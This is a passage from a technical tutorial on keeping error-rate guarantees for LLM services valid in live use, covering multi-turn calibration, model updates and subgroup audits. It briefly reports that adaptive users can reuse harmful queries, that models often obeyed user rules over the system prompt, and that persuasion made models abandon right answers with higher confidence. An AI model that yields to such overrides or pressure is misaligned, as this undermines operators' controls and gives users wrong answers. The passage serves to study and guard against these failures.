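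The red-team requests were also a fixed sample, whereas real attackers adapt to the service. Suppose one ordinary query in 1,000 gets a harmful reply, a risk of 0.1%. A user who discovers such a query can send it repeatedly and share it. The distribution of queries then depends on the prompt's weaknesses, so a sample collected beforehand can't represent it. Zollo and colleagues say it is unclear how to give a useful bound for an arbitrary shift without data from the shifted distribution. An operator can search for harmful queries before launch and block accounts that exploit them, but should describe the guarantee as covering ordinary use only.

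### Longer conversations

Most of the tests described so far used single questions. In a chat, the model's later answers also depend on the user's intervening messages. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models a question, then sent a message designed to persuade them to change their answer. The table shows the ECE of token confidence and stated confidence on trivia questions.

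| Model | Token, first turn | Token, second turn | Stated, first turn | Stated, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.436 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.264 | 0.309 |

Calibration worsened in every case, and Llama also became more overconfident. On two other question sets, the ECE of its token confidence rose by 0.14 and about 0.1. Llama switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. These are small, older models, and every follow-up was meant to change the model's answer, so ordinary follow-up questions may do less harm.

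The proposed remedy is a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, trained so that its estimates match accuracy at each turn. It lowered second-turn ECE on the trivia questions to between 0.02 and 0.09, but operators of closed models can't use it.

Another of their comparisons suggests a simpler option, which is to measure the token confidence of the model's latest answer as if it directly followed the original question, leaving out the conversation in between. Measured this way, Llama's second-turn ECE was 0.081 instead of 0.264, apparently on the same trivia questions. Qwen's was 0.247 instead of 0.334, and Gemma's was 0.103 instead of 0.155. An operator can do this if the provider returns token probabilities for text that the operator supplies.

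Without such access, the operator can still include whole conversations in the validation set, some with users who push back, and fit separate confidence cutoffs for first and later turns. Each conversation counts as a single data point, just as several queries from one user do.

### User instructions that contradict the system prompt

A system prompt may require the model to state its confidence, while a user asks for one word and no caveats. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simpler conflicts, in which the system prompt and the user's message set opposite formatting rules, such as at least ten sentences versus fewer than five. They tested 1,200 combinations of task and conflict, each in a short version and a longer, more realistic one.

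When there was only one rule, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 9.6% (Qwen 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of cases on average. Adding an instruction to the system prompt to always follow the system prompt's rule raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0% to 63.8% on the short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% on the long ones. The models seldom pointed out the conflict. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of cases.

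All six models are now old, and newer ones may follow system prompts more reliably. The experiment tested only formatting rules, so it doesn't show how often a user can turn off abstention or cautious wording. Still, a formatting rule that demands a one-word answer can leave no room to express uncertainty.

Conflicting instructions can invalidate the guarantee if they are more common in live use than in the validation set. Suppose a prompt has an error rate of 6% normally, and 30% when the user's instructions stop the model from abstaining. The overall error rate then exceeds a 10% limit once more than a sixth of queries contain such instructions, because $(10-6)/(30-6) = 1/6$. The operator can estimate that share from live traffic and include such queries in the validation set at the same rate. Code can also check that each reply contains a confidence estimate and, if it doesn't, request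 one in a separate call.

### Wrong examples in live use

Some services let users supply their own few-shot examples or documents. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a busy nurse who mislabels a non-urgent case as urgent in an example, which could distort the model's later recommendations. The paper's method limits how much such material can lower performance compared with giving the model no examples.

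The method relies on an earlier finding that wrong examples do most of their damage in the later layers of the network. It reads a provisional answer from each layer in the second half of the network, returns the first one with a confidence of at least $\lambda$, and skips the remaining layers. If no answer reaches $\lambda$, it asks the model the question without the examples.

To choose $\lambda$, the researchers run Learn then Test on the loss

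$$L = (\text{loss with the examples}) - (\text{loss without them}).$$

If each answer is either right or wrong, $L$ is 1 when the examples spoil a right answer, −1 when they fix a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The test requires losses between 0 and 1, so the researchers replace $L$ with $(L+1)/2$ and the limit $\tau$ with $(\tau+1)/2$. Earlier work instead set negative losses to zero, which ignores the benefit of good examples. If the examples fix 10 answers in 100 and spoil 6, the average loss is −0.04, below a limit of 0.05. With negative losses set to zero, the average would be 0.06, above the limit.

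The average loss stayed within the limit for four Llama models on eight classification tasks and for an older model, T5-Large, on questions about a supplied passage. On those questions, the software discarded 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without it was better 71% of the time. But the fallback alone gives little protection, because the software still used the other 97% of misleading passages.

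The guarantee also lets benefits to some users offset harm to others. If good examples correct 45 answers in 100 and bad ones make 40 wrong, the average loss is −0.05 and the threshold passes. Wynn and colleagues warn that their method improves safety on average but gives no strong guarantees for particular worst-case prompts.

Operators of closed models can't use this method either, because it needs access to the model's layers. They could instead ask each question twice, with and without the user's examples, and use the answer given with the examples only if its confidence is above a cutoff. Learn then Test could certify that cutoff with the same loss. This approach would keep the fallback but lose the early exit, double the number of calls, and need its own testing.

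### When the model changes

A provider may update a hosted model without changing its name. The validation losses were then measured on a model that is no longer in use. The new model may be more accurate in general and still exceed the limit under this prompt, because the same wording can affect two models very differently, as permission to say "I don't know" did. Confidence cutoffs have the same problem. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) points out that an update changes both the confidence scores and the error rate at a given score, so a guarantee based on the old scores doesn't carry over.

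Operators should request a fixed, dated version of the model if the provider offers one. They can also send the same few hundred queries every day and compare the answers, abstention rate and average confidence with earlier results. If token probabilities are available, rescoring a saved set of answers can reveal smaller changes, because probabilities can shift without changing the answer.

After an update, the direct approach is to test the prompt again on new queries. This requires less evidence than the original test because the operator is testing only one prompt and doesn't have to split the allowed failure probability among several candidates.

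The operator can instead test whether the update changed accuracy, which may take fewer labels. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, developed a method called SOLD that decides whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed within a chosen tolerance. Each query scores 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. If both versions give the same final answer, the score is 0 and no label is needed. For the rest, a judge model predicts the score, people label selected queries, and betting tests use those labels to correct the predictions. People can stop labelling as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and the chance of a wrong decision stays below a set level.

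The main question is which queries to label. Choosing those the judge is unsure about works badly with betting tests, though it seems natural. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right and predicts a score of 0.985. If the true score is −1, the prediction is off by 1.985. A query with a tenth of the usual chance of selection must count ten times as much to keep the estimate unbiased, so this one label would enter the calculation as −19.85. To allow for such a label, the stake must be about 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the evidence then builds up slowly even if no such label ever appears. SOLD avoids this by giving each query a chance of selection at least proportional to how far its true score could fall below the prediction.

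SOLD needed fewer labels than three alternatives in tests on four updates of open models, which used multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Choosing queries at random took 1.36 times as many labels as SOLD when it used the judge and 5.41 times as many when it didn't. Choosing the queries the judge was unsure about took 9.47 times as many. No method made a wrong decision in 9,600 runs. SOLD can still need many labels when the change is close to the tolerance. In a simulation with 3,000 queries, a gain of 7 points and a tolerance of 5, it needed 1,535 labels with a judge that was 84% accurate and 518 with a nearly perfect one.

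SOLD tests only the change in accuracy, so calibration and abstention need separate checks. Its result applies only to the queries in the test pool, and a small pool may not represent live use well. Even if accuracy stays within the tolerance, the original error limit may no longer hold. If a prompt had a certified error rate of at most 10% and the tolerance is 2 points, the new rate could be 12%. The method needs answers from both versions, so the operator should save the old model's answers before an update makes it unavailable.

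Khosravi and Huo's method is for models that change continually, such as a hospital assistant retrained every week. An automatic check, for example of drug doses, passes or fails every answer. The method runs a betting test for each of 15 confidence cutoffs and uses the most permissive cutoff whose test has passed. Its bound on the error rate among released answers holds at every moment, but exceeds the error limit by a margin that shrinks as the service releases more answers. The paper doesn't specify the constants in that margin. If the main one were 1, the margin would still be about 7 percentage points after 1,000 answers, which is a lot when the limit is 5%. The bound also assumes that the model's error rates change only gradually. The method is mainly useful when the check finishes after the reply goes out, because otherwise the operator can withhold the answers that fail.

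### What an average hides

Even if nothing changes, a limit on the average error rate doesn't protect any particular person, as Zollo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the limit is 10% and a user sends 20 queries, each with a 10% chance of a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the user has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

Some groups of users can have a much higher error rate than the average. If a group sends a share $g$ of the queries, an average limit of $\alpha$ implies only that the group's error rate is at most $\alpha/g$. With a 10% limit, a group that sends half the queries could have an error rate of 20%, and one that sends a tenth could get only wrong answers. To protect known groups, the operator has to test each one separately. With ten groups and an overall failure probability of 5%, the operator needs to check at least 51 answers per group to prove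 a 10% limit, even if all of them are right.

The operator may not know in advance which groups to test, especially after an update that helps most users and harms a few. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor can search for groups with low accuracy while labelling. The auditor tests the hypothesis that accuracy is at least some threshold in every group that makes up 5% or more of the queries. At each step, the auditor chooses a group based on earlier results, draws a random query from it, and bets that answers in that group are wrong more often than the threshold allows.

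The researchers applied this to a system that extracts 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time depending on the category. They set the threshold at 83%. Suppose the auditor bets on an accuracy of 63%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by $0.37/0.17 \approx 2.18$, and each right one by $0.63/0.83 \approx 0.76$. In the weakest category, the wealth would reach 20, enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, after about 18 labels. The same bet on random queries from all categories would reduce the wealth on average and would not reliably find the problem.

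A system can pass an audit because the auditor searched badly. In experiments with a planted weakness, audits that sampled evenly across known groups often passed the system. An automatic auditor that was not given the categories learned from the text to concentrate on the weak ones. An operator should therefore report both the result and how the auditor searched, and should not describe a pass as proof that every group is safe.

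### When to test again

Between full tests, the operator can have people label a small random sample of live responses and run a betting test in the opposite direction, so that wealth grows when the model makes mistakes. For a 10% limit, one suitable bet doubles the wealth after each wrong answer and multiplies it by 0.89 after each right one. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value. If the true error rate stays at or below 10%, the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%. If the error rate rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 70 labels on average. At 15%, this bet would take nearly 800 labels, and even the best stake for that error rate would take about 250.

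A long run of good answers reduces the wealth to almost nothing, which delays the alarm if a problem begins later. The operator can avoid this by dividing the initial money among several bets that start at different times, as the most successful variant in the auditing experiments did. The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the risk is below the limit, so the operator still needs to run full tests regularly.

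Repeating the full test requires the same correction as testing multiple candidates. Dividing a 5% failure probability among 12 monthly tests keeps the chance of a false approval during the year to at most 5%. With a 10% limit on the error rate and 1,000 queries per test, the correction reduces the number of errors permitted by the exact binomial test from 84 to 75.

A reasonable schedule for a busy service might look like this. A small or low-risk service could use longer intervals.

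| When | What to check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every response | Model version, settings and prompt match those tested | Restore the tested version |
| Daily | Answers and confidence on saved queries | Treat the model as new and test again |
| Weekly | A random sample of live responses, labelled by people | Run a full test when the wealth reaches 20 |
| Monthly | Mix of queries, abstention rate and average confidence, separately for first and later turns | Score new queries, or reweight the old scores |
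| Quarterly | Full test on new queries and conversations, and an audit for weak groups | Withhold more answers or change the prompt, then test on new queries |

Some events should trigger a full test immediately:

- a new model version
- any change to the system prompt, examples, decoding settings or document sources
- a new group of users
- a change in facts or policies that makes old reference answers wrong.

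Until the new test is complete, the operator can keep using the tested model version if it is still available, or have people check more of the answers. If neither is possible, the operator should stop telling users that the old limit applies.
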